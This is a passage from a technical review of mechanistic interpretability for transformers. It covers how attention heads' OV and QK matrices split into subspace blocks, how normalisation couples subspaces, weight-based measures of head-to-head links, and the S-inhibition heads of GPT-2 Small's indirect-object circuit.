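A graph of heads would show an "adding" head and a "contrasting" head, while a shorter description of the total would be that the layer writes the name that occurs once. The shorter description omits the important fact that the two outputs added at the destination come from different sources. The first head attends to both names in the opening clause, and the second attends to the repeated name at its later position and to the name that occurs once. Also, $u$ and $v$ change with the names in the sentence, so they are not two fixed subspaces of a partition.

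### Three heads, two connections

Suppose a layer reads from two one-dimensional subspaces, $a$ and $b$, and writes into two others, $c$ and $d$. Every block is then a single number. Head 1 moves $a$ to $c$ with strength 0.6. Head 2 moves $a$ to $c$ with strength 0.4 and $b$ to $d$ with strength 0.5. Head 3 moves $b$ to $d$ with strength 0.5. With columns for $a$ and $b$ and rows for $c$ and $d$, the blocks add up as follows when all three heads put their full attention on the same token:

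$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The four head-level blocks have become two connections of strength 1.0, which is the saving Huang and Hahn had in mind. The example contains sharing, because two heads contribute to each connection, and splitting, because head 2 contributes to both. The earlier formula for the number of connections gives $C=2$, with $H=3$, $m=4/3$ and $k=2$.

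Now let head 2 put only half of its attention on that token, while heads 1 and 3 stay as they were. The totals from the token fall to

$$a\to c:\ 0.6+0.5\times0.4=0.8,\qquad b\to d:\ 0.5\times0.5+0.5=0.75$$

If the rest of head 2's attention goes to one other token, head 2 adds 0.2 of that token's $a$ to $c$ and 0.25 of its $b$ to $d$. Subspace $c$ then contains a mix of $a$ from two tokens, in proportions that depend on how the move from $a$ to $c$ was split between heads 1 and 2. "Move $a$ to $c$" is therefore no longer enough to predict the layer's output.

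For any attention weights, the totals from the token are

$$a\to c:\ 0.6A^1+0.4A^2,\qquad b\to d:\ 0.5A^2+0.5A^3$$

Since $A^2$ appears in both expressions, the two connections are not independent mechanisms. Anything that draws head 2's attention away weakens both. A graph with one edge from $a$ to $c$ and another from $b$ to $d$ omits this dependence unless it also records that the edges share a head.

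We also can't tell from the totals what each head does. The table compares the original heads with two alternatives that behave identically when all the heads attend fully to the same token.

| Heads' blocks | Totals at full attention | Totals when head 2 attends by half |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $a\to c$ 1.0, $b\to d$ 1.0 | $a\to c$ 0.8, $b\to d$ 0.75 |
| Head 1 has all of $a\to c$, head 3 all of $b\to d$, head 2 nothing | $a\to c$ 1.0, $b\to d$ 1.0 | $a\to c$ 1.0, $b\to d$ 1.0 |
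| Original, plus $a\to d$ of 0.7 in head 1 and −0.7 in head 2 | $a\to c$ 1.0, $b\to d$ 1.0 | $a\to c$ 0.8, $b\to d$ 0.75, $a\to d$ 0.35 |

In the last row, two blocks cancel at full attention, so a connection becomes visible only when head 2 attends elsewhere. More generally, one can add any matrices to the heads' OV matrices without changing the output, provided that the added matrices sum to zero, the heads have the same attention pattern, and each resulting OV matrix stays within the rank its bottleneck allows.

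Removing head 2 also has a different effect in each case. It reduces the original totals to 0.6 and 0.5, has no effect in the second row, and in the third also exposes an $a\to d$ connection of 0.7. A circuit that lists only the totals is identical in all three cases, so it fails the completeness test. Labelling each edge with the heads that contribute to it and their shares would repair the circuit, but would bring back the four head-level blocks that the merger was meant to remove.

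So heads can be merged without error if they always attend alike, and approximately if their patterns are close. The error grows with the difference between the patterns and with the size of the blocks. But if two heads with the same pattern read from different subspaces, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* weakly suggests for heads that attend to the previous token, their blocks belong to separate connections.

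### Attention scores do not add up across heads

The QK matrix splits into blocks in the same way. The score that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, before the softmax, is

$$x_i^{\top}W^h_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_{s,t}\left(z_i^{(s)}\right)^{\top}\left(P_s\,W^h_{QK}\,P_t^{\top}\right)z_j^{(t)}$$

Each term compares one subspace at the attending position with one at the position that might receive attention. For example, a head that attends to the previous token may compare only the subspaces that encode position.

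Huang, Bakalova, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, used this kind of split to turn small transformers into programs. In the first layer, the stream contains only a token and a position, so each head has four possible comparisons: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The program computes a table of scores for each comparison, adds the four tables, and applies the softmax to the sum. It then uses the resulting weights to average the tokens and, separately, the positions. It repeats this for each head and never adds scores from different heads, because each head has its own softmax.

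Suppose a head has to choose between two tokens, and one block gives the first token a score 2 points higher than the second. The first token then receives $e^2/(e^2+1)$ of the attention, or 88%. A second head with the same block also gives it 88%, so the average over the two heads is 88%. Adding the two blocks, as one adds OV blocks, would produce a lead of 4 points and an incorrect prediction of 98%.

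Within one head, scores add up, and the exponential turns their sum into a product. A head with two comparisons therefore favours tokens that satisfy both. For example, among four tokens, one might match the attending position by content, one by location, one by both and one by neither, with each match adding 2 points to the score. A head that makes both comparisons puts 78% of its attention on the token with two matches. If one head compares content and another compares location, each puts 44% on that token and another 44% on the token that matches only by the property that head compares. Making both comparisons in one head works roughly like "and", while splitting them between two heads works more like "or". A circuit that listed the two comparisons without showing whether they belong to the same head would look the same in both cases.

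"Several heads perform one connection" therefore has two meanings. On the OV side, each head contributes part of a total, while on the QK side, each head applies the same rule separately. Listing the QK rule once shortens the explanation, but its strengths in different heads must not be added together. However, a weighted sum of several heads' attention patterns can follow a rule that no single head follows.

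The two sides also depend on each other, because OV blocks merge only if the complete attention patterns agree. Two heads may have the same position-with-position block and still attend differently because one of them also compares tokens. Two heads with different QK matrices may also attend identically, because a term that depends only on the attending position adds the same amount to all of that position's scores, and the softmax cancels it. Comparing QK matrices entry by entry can therefore understate how alike two heads are.

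### Matching the partitions of different layers

A real subspace circuit needs a partition on each side of a layer, with separately trained matrices $R_{\text{prev}}$ and $R_{\text{next}}$. A head's block then becomes $P_t^{\text{next}}\,W^h_{OV}\,(P_s^{\text{prev}})^{\top}$, which is no harder to compute. But the stream also has a skip connection, meaning that whatever was in it stays there while the layer adds its update $u$. In the new coordinates,

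$$R_{\text{next}}(x+u)=R_{\text{next}}R_{\text{prev}}^{\top}\,z_{\text{prev}}+R_{\text{next}}\,u$$

The matrix $R_{\text{next}}R_{\text{prev}}^{\top}$ shows where the contents of each old subspace end up in the new partition when no component changes them. It is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector and only redistributes the vector's contents among the new subspaces. If an old and a new subspace match perfectly, the block between them is a rotation and the other blocks in its row and column are zero.

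When two partitions disagree, the circuit shows connections that don't correspond to any computation in the model. Suppose the new axes in a plane are rotated 30 degrees from the old ones. A message that lay along one old axis now has components of 87% and 50% of its length along the two new axes, or 75% and 25% of its squared length. The circuit would show the message splitting in two, although the model had not changed it.

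These skip blocks also matter when a head deletes information. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back the negative of what they read, which clears space for later layers. Such a head's block in the formula is negative and cancels the skip block. Someone who looked only at the heads would mistake this removal for a strong connection.

In GPT-2 Small, layer 9 is the only layer with a partition from Huang and Hahn both before and after it. There are 12 subspaces before the layer and 13 after it, so the skip connection and every head each have 156 blocks. The same product of matrices could also be used to test whether the position subspaces after layers 4 and 9 are one variable, since the skip connection runs through all the layers between them. Huang and Hahn released the trained matrices, so the calculation takes little compute, but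 they did not report it.

### Normalisation couples the subspaces

In GPT-2 and most later models, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream vector at each position to a standard length before the heads read it. GPT-2's version also subtracts the average entry, but this step is linear and causes no trouble here. Elhage and colleagues fold normalisation into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that scaling is a problem for subspace circuits.

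Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, worked out the consequences. With the partition's notation, and leaving out constant factors, a head that reads only subspace $s$ receives

$$\frac{P_s x}{\lVert x\rVert}=\frac{z^{(s)}}{\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert z^{(t)}\rVert^2}}$$

The denominator depends on every subspace. Suppose $z^{(s)}$ has length 3 and the rest of the stream has length 4, so the total length is 5 and the head reads 0.6. If the rest grows to length 6, the head reads 0.45, even though nothing in $s$ has changed. Menary and colleagues prove that heads can read subspaces without this interference only if the subspaces are mutually orthogonal and the content of each has a constant length.

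NDM guarantees the first condition but not the second. Huang and Hahn's example activations in subspace 9 after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small have lengths between 10 and 50, but the length reaches about 2,000 at end-of-text tokens. At those tokens, this subspace shrinks what heads can read from all the other subspaces.

How much interference matters in practice is less certain. Menary and colleagues studied small transformers trained on numerical addition. When they weighted each vector by the attention it received, 90% of the lengths were within 20% of the median, so the models had learned to keep the denominator fairly steady. They then added artificial noise to the lengths of the query, key and value vectors. Heads with at least 95% of their attention on one token rarely switched to another. Making 1% of these cases switch took 11% noise, or 7.5% and 5.5% in two variants of the model. But 1%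 noise in all layers cut accuracy by about 10%, mostly through heads whose attention was more spread out.

Rescaling the query multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so it cannot change which token has the highest score. Rescaling the keys can change which token scores highest, because each position has its own length. On the OV side, any change in length directly changes what the head copies. The strength of a subspace connection is therefore accurate only to within the spread of the lengths, which was mostly ±20% in these models.

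Menary and colleagues observed only the effect of simulated noise, not real interference. They also tried a design that avoids the problem by normalising after the head has read its subspace. It was about as accurate on familiar problems (91.0% against 91.4%) but worse on harder ones (46.8% against 66.7% for the hardest), so making the subspaces easy to separate did not improve the model's performance on this task.

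A simpler remedy is to replace the varying scale with a constant, which makes the block formulas exact. Huang and colleagues do this in their translation, citing experiments by Baroni and colleagues (2025) in which language models fine-tuned to work with a constant scale lost little performance. In Huang and colleagues' own small models, the replacement tended to work when the model had learned a rule that also held for inputs longer than those in training. Neither result shows that an unmodified GPT-2 would behave the same after the replacement.

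### MLP layers have no blocks

An MLP cannot be split into blocks that each map one subspace to another, because its output is not a sum of separate responses to each subspace. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contents of two one-dimensional subspaces and can each be 0 or 1. The neuron is active only if both are 1. A function of $a$ plus a function of $b$ cannot reproduce this, because in such a sum, two inputs that have no effect alone also have no effect together. An edge for this neuron would have to join both subspaces to the output.

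A linear approximation of the MLP around one input would have blocks, but it would change from input to input, so the circuit would lose the generality that made subspaces attractive. The gap is large, since MLPs made up most of the components in some of the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted.

Huang and colleagues treat each MLP as an arbitrary function of all the variables available at its position. They then try to replace it with a sum of functions of single variables, and each of those with a simple operation, such as keeping only the largest entry. They accept the result if the simplified program matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs for small models that handled longer inputs correctly, but it did not work for models that failed on longer inputs.

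Their method also shows why a subspace description can need fewer variables. An exact program keeps every path through the network separate. Each head creates a new variable from each existing one, and each MLP adds one more, so a layer with $H$ heads turns $n$ variables into $n(1+H)+1$. Starting from two variables, token and position, GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would end up with about 49 trillion. All of them would have to fit into 768 dimensions, so later layers could not distinguish most of them. A subspace circuit groups information by where it lies in the residual stream, whatever path it took, so the number of nodes per layer stays small. Huang and colleagues instead keep the program manageable by pruning it in stages as they unfold it, and the remaining variables still belong to individual heads.

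### A model described with four subspaces

A description in terms of subspaces can be complete if the model is small enough. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Given a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, the model had to produce the matching label. It learned an induction head, which predicts "B" after a second "A" if "A B" appeared earlier.

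There were 32 possible tokens and 32 positions, each with its own vector. Muşat and colleagues found that the model only ever uses four subspaces of the residual stream:

| Subspace | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The token and position the model starts with |
| 2 | Tokens and positions that the first head has copied from subspace 1 |
| 3 | Tokens and positions that the second head has copied from subspace 1 |
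| 4 | Tokens and positions that the second head has copied from subspace 2 |

Every subspace has one direction for each token and each position, so a researcher can read the weight matrices as tables. The large entries in the first layer's QK table are just off the diagonal of the position-with-position block, and they make each position attend to the one before it. At "B", the first head therefore fetches "A" and writes it into subspace 2. The second layer's QK table compares the current token in subspace 1 with the fetched token in subspace 2. At the final "A", this comparison makes the second head attend to "B" and copy it from subspace 1 into subspace 3, where the output matrix reads the answer.

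The tables give the attention scores and the output for any input, apart from noise left over from training. The second head also copies the fetched "A" into subspace 4, because its OV matrix acts on everything in the stream. This connection exists in the weights but doesn't significantly affect the answer, because the output matrix makes little use of subspace 4.

Muşat and colleagues then analysed a simplified version that places each head's output beside the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps the subspaces separate by construction. They proved that, under idealised training conditions, 19 numbers determine all the model's weights, whatever its size. Only three grew large in training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the final item with the fetched items, and one sends the retrieved label to the output. When the researchers held the other 16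 at zero, the model learned the task slightly faster.

Subspaces make the explanation of this model more informative, because they specify what each link carries and make the attention rules explicit. They do not make it shorter, since a component circuit would contain just two heads and the links between them. The model cannot show whether subspaces remove redundancy among heads, because it has one head per layer and every sum over heads therefore has a single term. Muşat and colleagues also did not need an algorithm like NDM to find the subspaces, which follow directly from the embeddings and the two OV matrices. In a model with 12 heads per layer, the same construction would give each head its own subspaces, and a researcher would still have to find out which ones coincide.

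## Telling real connections from chance overlap in the weights

A graph read directly from the weights is likely to be dense, whether its nodes are subspaces or whole heads. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 Small could influence a given later head, because most write at least a little into the subspaces from which the later head computes its queries and keys.

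Some overlap would occur even without training. A head reads 64 of the 768 dimensions, so on average a twelfth of the squared length of a vector in a random direction, or about 29% of its length, lies in the subspace that the head reads. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Each pair can connect through the later head's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 possible links. A graph that keeps most of them is no shorter than the 26-head IOI circuit, so the saving that Huang and Hahn hope for requires a good way of discarding links.

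### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure of how strongly two heads connect, the composition score:

$$C(R,W)=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the OV matrix of the earlier head. The later head reads through the matrix $R$, which is $W_{QK}$ for its keys, $W_{QK}^{\top}$ for its queries and $W_{OV}$ for its values. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

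Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what the score averages over. SVD splits a matrix into ordered pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each with a strength called its singular value. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives the identity

$$C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}p_k\,q_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

where $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the later head's $k$-th input direction and the earlier head's $\ell$-th output direction, and $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ are those directions' shares of each matrix's total squared strength. If the two matrices have random orientations, $C^2$ averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 Small, that corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

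A signal that occupies one dimension barely changes this average. Suppose both heads spread their strength evenly over 64 directions, and one output direction matches one input direction exactly while the rest are random. The match adds $1/64\times1/64$ to $C^2$, which raises the score from 0.036 to 0.039. Yet one direction may be enough to carry the whole message, such as whether the repeated name came first or second.

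Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that pairs of heads that interact in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then scored the earlier head's singular directions one at a time. For one pair, an S-inhibition head and a name mover, one of the S-inhibition head's 64 directions scored five standard deviations above their average.

The refinement did not help with the link between a previous-token head (head 4.11, meaning head 11 of layer 4) and an induction head. No single direction stood out, probably because the link has to transmit a token's identity, which takes many dimensions. The score for whole matrices does find this link. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, head 4.11 ranks first among the heads that write to the keys of each of the model's five main induction heads. Finding both narrow and broad links therefore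 requires both versions of the score.

### How much overlap is more than chance?

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* raises a different objection to the composition score, which is that a few strong directions can dominate it. The projection kernel ignores strength and compares only the subspaces:

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i=\lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert_F^2$$

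The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the earlier head writes to, and those of $U'$ do the same for the subspace from which the later head computes its queries, keys or values. The first principal angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If two subspaces have $n$ directions in common and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals $n$.

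For two random subspaces in GPT-2 Small, the kernel averages $64^2/768\approx5.3$, with a standard deviation of 0.11. One exactly shared direction would raise it to about 6.2, nearly eight standard deviations above that average. A connection through a single direction is therefore detectable in principle, provided that random subspaces are the right baseline.

The kernel recovers known heads better than the composition score does. Its developers ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top-ranked pairs picked out heads with a known role in IOI. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.25, the kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. But for links through values, two standard measures of matrix similarity did better than the kernel. The test counts any pair of IOI heads as correct, whether or not the circuit connects them. Some links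 in the circuit, from duplicate-token and induction heads to an S-inhibition head, were missing from the kernel's top 30.

The two measures rank all pairs similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, but among pairs that either measure puts in its top 3%, the correlations range from −0.25 to 0.19. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself. Still, a graph would include these pairs, so the choice of measure largely determines which links a reader sees.

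*The Communication Map of a Transformer* keeps the composition score and tests it against two definitions of chance. The first holds the singular values fixed and rotates one head's matrix at random relative to the other's. The mean and variance of $C^2$ under such rotations have exact formulas, so each link's distance from chance can be measured in standard deviations. In a freshly initialised model, 2% of links are at least two standard deviations above chance and 2% are at least two below. In the trained GPT-2 Small, those figures are 47% and 42%.

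A random rotation is therefore too weak a baseline. Links above the threshold typically exceed chance by 15 to 18 standard deviations, so the single shared direction in the earlier example, which exceeds it by about eight, would not stand out.

Links can also be weaker than chance, which means that the later head reads from directions closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's output than a random rotation would produce. This is true of 65% of links through values. In Pythia-160M, a small open model with public training checkpoints, strong links appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and most of the shift below chance came later. This fits the idea that training moves different information into separate subspaces, though the weights alone are not enough to identify that information.

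The second definition of chance compares each link with others of its own kind, meaning links through the same channel (queries, keys or values) between heads the same number of layers apart:

$$z_e=\frac{C_e-\mathrm{median}}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. A standard correction for multiple tests then limits the expected share of false links to 5%. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 links, or 3.7%.

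That is a much sparser graph, but the method assumes sparsity by treating the typical link as noise. The 5% limit holds only if most links are noise. If a large share of ordinary-looking links carried signals, the method would discard most of those links. The figure of 1,051 is a count of unusually strong links, not an estimate of how many links the model uses.

An algorithm that groups densely linked heads put all five main induction heads into one community of 30. Replacing the outputs of those 30 heads with their averages destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence, while doing the same to matched random sets of heads typically destroyed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. So the links identify a group of heads that copying depends on, but the experiment can't confirm any single link, because disabling a head cuts all its links at once.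 The result was less clear in some other models. In GPT-Neo-125M, replacing random sets with the same number of heads per layer destroyed 97.1%, almost as much as replacing the community.

A second experiment tested a two-dimensional subspace, chosen by pooling the directions that all the heads read and write, taking the ten most widely shared, and keeping the two that carried the most information about position relative to tokens. Deleting these two dimensions from the stream at every layer destroyed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random dimensions destroyed at most 3%. But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats per token. At the upper end, the model predicts text about as badly as random guessing would, so these directions matter for much more than copying.

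A subspace circuit would need its own definition of chance. If a head's OV matrix had a random orientation relative to the partition, its block from subspace $s$ to subspace $t$ would contain, on average, this share of the matrix's squared entries:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\lVert B^h_{ts}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W^h_{OV}\rVert_F^2}=\frac{d_s\,d_t}{d^2}$$

The share expected by chance is 0.17% for two 32-dimensional subspaces and 2.8% for two 128-dimensional ones. A rule that kept the largest blocks would therefore favour large subspaces even if the weights had no structure. Dividing by the expected share removes this bias, but it may still leave a dense graph because trained heads differ from chance nearly everywhere.

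### Following a signal through one input

Franco and Crovella avoid the question of chance by looking at what a head does with a particular text. Their method, sparse attention decomposition, applies SVD to a head's QK matrix. Apart from bias terms, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ becomes a sum of 64 terms:

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k^{\top}x_i)(v_k^{\top}x_j)$$

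Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular directions and $\sigma_k$ is the singular value. The trace then works backwards through the model:

1. It starts with a head that puts more than half its attention on one token. It skips the first token of the text, where heads tend to put attention they have no use for.
2. It discards as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 9, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four would cancel, leaving 9 and 4 as the signal.
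3. For each earlier head, it measures how much the head's output $o_i$ adds along the remaining directions, $\sum_{k}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,u_k^{\top}o_i$. It does the same at position $j$ with $v_k$.
4. At each position, it keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, and repeats the process for those heads.

The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. This was also true on 256 extracts of unrelated text, so it is not specific to IOI sentences.

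Franco and Crovella ran the trace on 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers. When they skipped the second step and used all 64 terms, the result contained few of the known heads and was unusable. With that step, the links that occurred more than 170 times connected 21 heads. Eleven of these were among the 16 heads in Wang and colleagues' 2022 circuit that the trace could have reached. The other ten are not necessarily errors. The full trace includes a head outside that circuit that attends to the verb (such as "gave") and feeds an S-inhibition head.

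This method also has the most direct causal test, because it can alter one link at a time. Subtracting a link's signal usually reduced the correct name's lead, and adding the signal a second time usually increased it, although each change typically altered the length of the residual stream vector by less than 1%. In one exception, removing signals only at the input of one name mover lowered its attention score as expected but improved the model's answers, so a head can evidently use a link that doesn't help with the task.

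The noise rule is crude, as Franco and Crovella acknowledge. It always discards negative terms, which help determine when a head does not attend to a token. When the heads they examined were not attending, a completely different set of directions accounted for the score.

Singular directions may also not match anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy model with one attention head and 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained the head to attend when one feature was present at the first position and another at the second. A single pair of singular directions aligned with the two features. For an idealised version, they proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they overlap only moderately.

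The alignment also held in a larger toy model with 20 pairs of features, but each pair had a different target strength. If two pairs had equal singular values, SVD could return any rotated mixture of them, and only the subspace they span would be well defined. Interpreting a signal's subspace as a whole is therefore safer than interpreting each of its directions separately.

### Do strong links join heads that are active together?

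*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from brain imaging to compare the weights directly with activity. It defines the structural connectivity between two heads as the composition score without the division, $\lVert RW\rVert_F$, summed over queries, keys and values. Functional connectivity is the correlation between the lengths of the two heads' outputs across many tokens of ordinary text, after removing the part that the length of the whole residual stream vector explains.

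The two measures were almost unrelated across all pairs of an earlier and a later head, with correlations of −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads. The correlation varied with depth. In Pythia it was 0.40 among the earliest layers and −0.07 among the last, while in GPT-2 it was 0.20 in both the middle and the late layers.

The activity measure does contain useful information. Grouping GPT-2's heads by joint activity partly recovered the seven IOI classes, with much better agreement than shuffled labels gave. In Llama, where sets of four heads share key and value weights, correlations between heads in the same set were about twice as strong as those between heads in different sets in the same layer.

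Even so, the near-zero correlations do not show that strong links in the weights go unused. The length of a head's output does not capture a message that changes only the output's direction. Merullo and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads signal the first or second name by writing to opposite sides of zero along a line, and the two messages could have the same length. Two heads can also be active together because both respond to a third, without any link between them. Li and colleagues did not run interventions that could distinguish these cases. Their result is still a reason not to predict activity from the strength of a link.

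| Method | Input | Models | Links kept | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention decomposition | Weights, plus activations on each prompt | GPT-2 Small | Those from heads supplying 70% of a signal | Removing or doubling single signals |
| Projection kernel | Weights | GPT-2 Small, BLOOM-560M, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Top 20 each for queries, keys and values | None |
| Communication map | Weights | Seven, up to Pythia-6.9B | 1,051 of 28,512 in GPT-2 Small; about 115,000 of 1.5 million in Pythia-2.8B | Disabling a community of heads; deleting two dimensions |
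| Transformer connectomics | Weights, plus activity on up to 100,000 tokens | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Llama-3.1-8B | All pairs compared, none discarded | None |

### Potential connections and circuits for every input

In the formula for sparse attention decomposition, the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strength $\sigma_k$ are fixed by the weights and define a potential connection. The factors $u_k^{\top}x_i$ and $v_k^{\top}x_j$ depend on the text and determine whether the connection contributes on that text. If either factor is zero, the term is zero, however large $\sigma_k$ is.

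*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits query and key matrices into parameter subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces learned so that few are needed on any input. One query subcomponent in layer 1 responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "be", but on some of these verbs it has no effect on the model's output. It affects the output only when the text also contains a token that activates a key subcomponent with which it interacts strongly.

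A graph of potential connections holds for every input, as Huang and Hahn wanted, but it does not identify the connections that produce a particular behaviour. Sparse attention decomposition uses the text to identify them, so its graph may change when the text does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) extends this approach by searching for the signals that cause one head to attend to one token in one prompt.

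Within a single task, the links a model uses can be fairly stable. Across the IOI prompts, one S-inhibition head consistently relied on about the same six singular directions. But a circuit for every input has to include every link that any text uses. If each behaviour used its own random 5% of the links, 20 behaviours would together use 64% of them and 50 would use 92%. Real behaviours reuse heads, so the total would grow more slowly, but the circuit for all text could still be large even if the circuit for one task is small.

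A fixed circuit could still work if it listed each connection with the conditions under which the model uses it, some of which are in the QK blocks. Those conditions would have to count towards the explanation's length.

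## Several heads writing into one shared subspace

Sharing should be easiest to find among heads that appear to send the same kind of signal. Two good candidates in GPT-2 Small are the four S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, and the previous-token heads, whose output the induction heads use. In both groups, several heads pass similar information to the same later heads, but it is harder to show that they write it in the same directions.

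### The S-inhibition heads

Merullo and colleagues found that in each of the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), one singular direction fitted the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 far better than the rest. This was not the direction the head writes most strongly. In head 7.9, for instance, it ranked seventh in strength (index 6). Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two strongly matching directions, which feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

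To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers deleted them from the weights one at a time:

$$W_{OV}\;\to\;W_{OV}-\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

They then measured how much more attention head 9.9 pays to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the best-aligned direction from a single S-inhibition head reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. When they kept only the best-aligned direction in each of the four heads and deleted the other 63, the difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four directions out of 256 preserved nearly half of it. Keeping each head's strongest direction instead left a difference of only 0.04.

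Merullo and colleagues also tested what the signal encodes by replacing the whole output of an S-inhibition head with a vector along its best-aligned direction and varying the vector's length and sign. On 200 IOI sentences, one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name and the other made it avoid the second, whichever name was repeated. The vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the sentence, so the direction must encode relative position rather than the name itself. Other singular directions and randomly chosen heads had no such effect. Adding the two-dimensional duplicate-token signal at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads, also changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

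The results also hold up reasonably well against the worry about patching illusions. The S-inhibition directions, which are read from the weights, did almost as well as a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this task using gradients. Patching the S-inhibition directions between closely matched sentences removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead and made the model choose the other name 35% of the time, compared with 111.5% and 45.1% for the optimised direction.

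### One line or several?

Head 9.9 reads from all four S-inhibition heads, but those heads may not all write along the same line. A head's queries can read from 64 dimensions, so two earlier heads could each write into a different part of that subspace. Merullo and colleagues compared the writing heads with the reading head, not with one another.

Their second task gives indirect evidence. In the Laundry List task, a text lists several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. With more than two objects, varying the signal from one head could move head 9.9's attention only to the first or last object. Varying three S-inhibition directions together could also move it to the objects in between, and each object had its own wedge of the three-dimensional space. If the three heads wrote along one line, they could do no more together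 than one head writing more strongly. The heads therefore seem to write in different directions within a shared space of about three dimensions. They look interchangeable on IOI sentences because choosing between two names requires only one dimension.

This space also seems to limit how long a list the model can handle. The wedges began to break up at around nine or ten objects. When the researchers set the values along the three directions to a point that suited the correct answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. They chose the point using the answer's position in the list, so the gain shows what head 9.9 can read, not what the model could work out by itself.

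Heads that write to the same reader don't all do the same job, either. The singular direction that best matched head 9.9 belongs to head 8.3, which is not an S-inhibition head. Deleting that direction changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to pick out plausible continuations. After a verb such as "reading", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that suited the verb and about 5% to one that did not. Treating everything that feeds head 9.9's queries as one connection would therefore mix two signals.

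In Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 Small, Merullo and colleagues found only one inhibition head, which influences one name mover mainly through a single direction. A subspace circuit could describe both models in the same way, even though GPT-2 Small uses four heads and Pythia uses one. This is an advantage over a component circuit. But Pythia has no group of S-inhibition heads to merge, so models don't always have several heads sharing a subspace.

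Later work supports partial overlap. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares heads' query subspaces with each other, and does the same for their key, value and output subspaces. Two GPT-2 heads from the same IOI class overlapped more than two heads not in the same class about 81% of the time, but most of the pairs with the greatest overlap did not share a class. Average precision, which would be 1 if all the same-class pairs ranked first, was only 0.047. This is still better than chance because same-class pairs are rare. For example, only 15 of the 10,296 pairs are pairs of induction heads. The output subspace of S-inhibition head 8.10 also overlapped strongly with the query subspaces of a name mover and two backup name movers, so several heads can read the same signal, just as several can write it.

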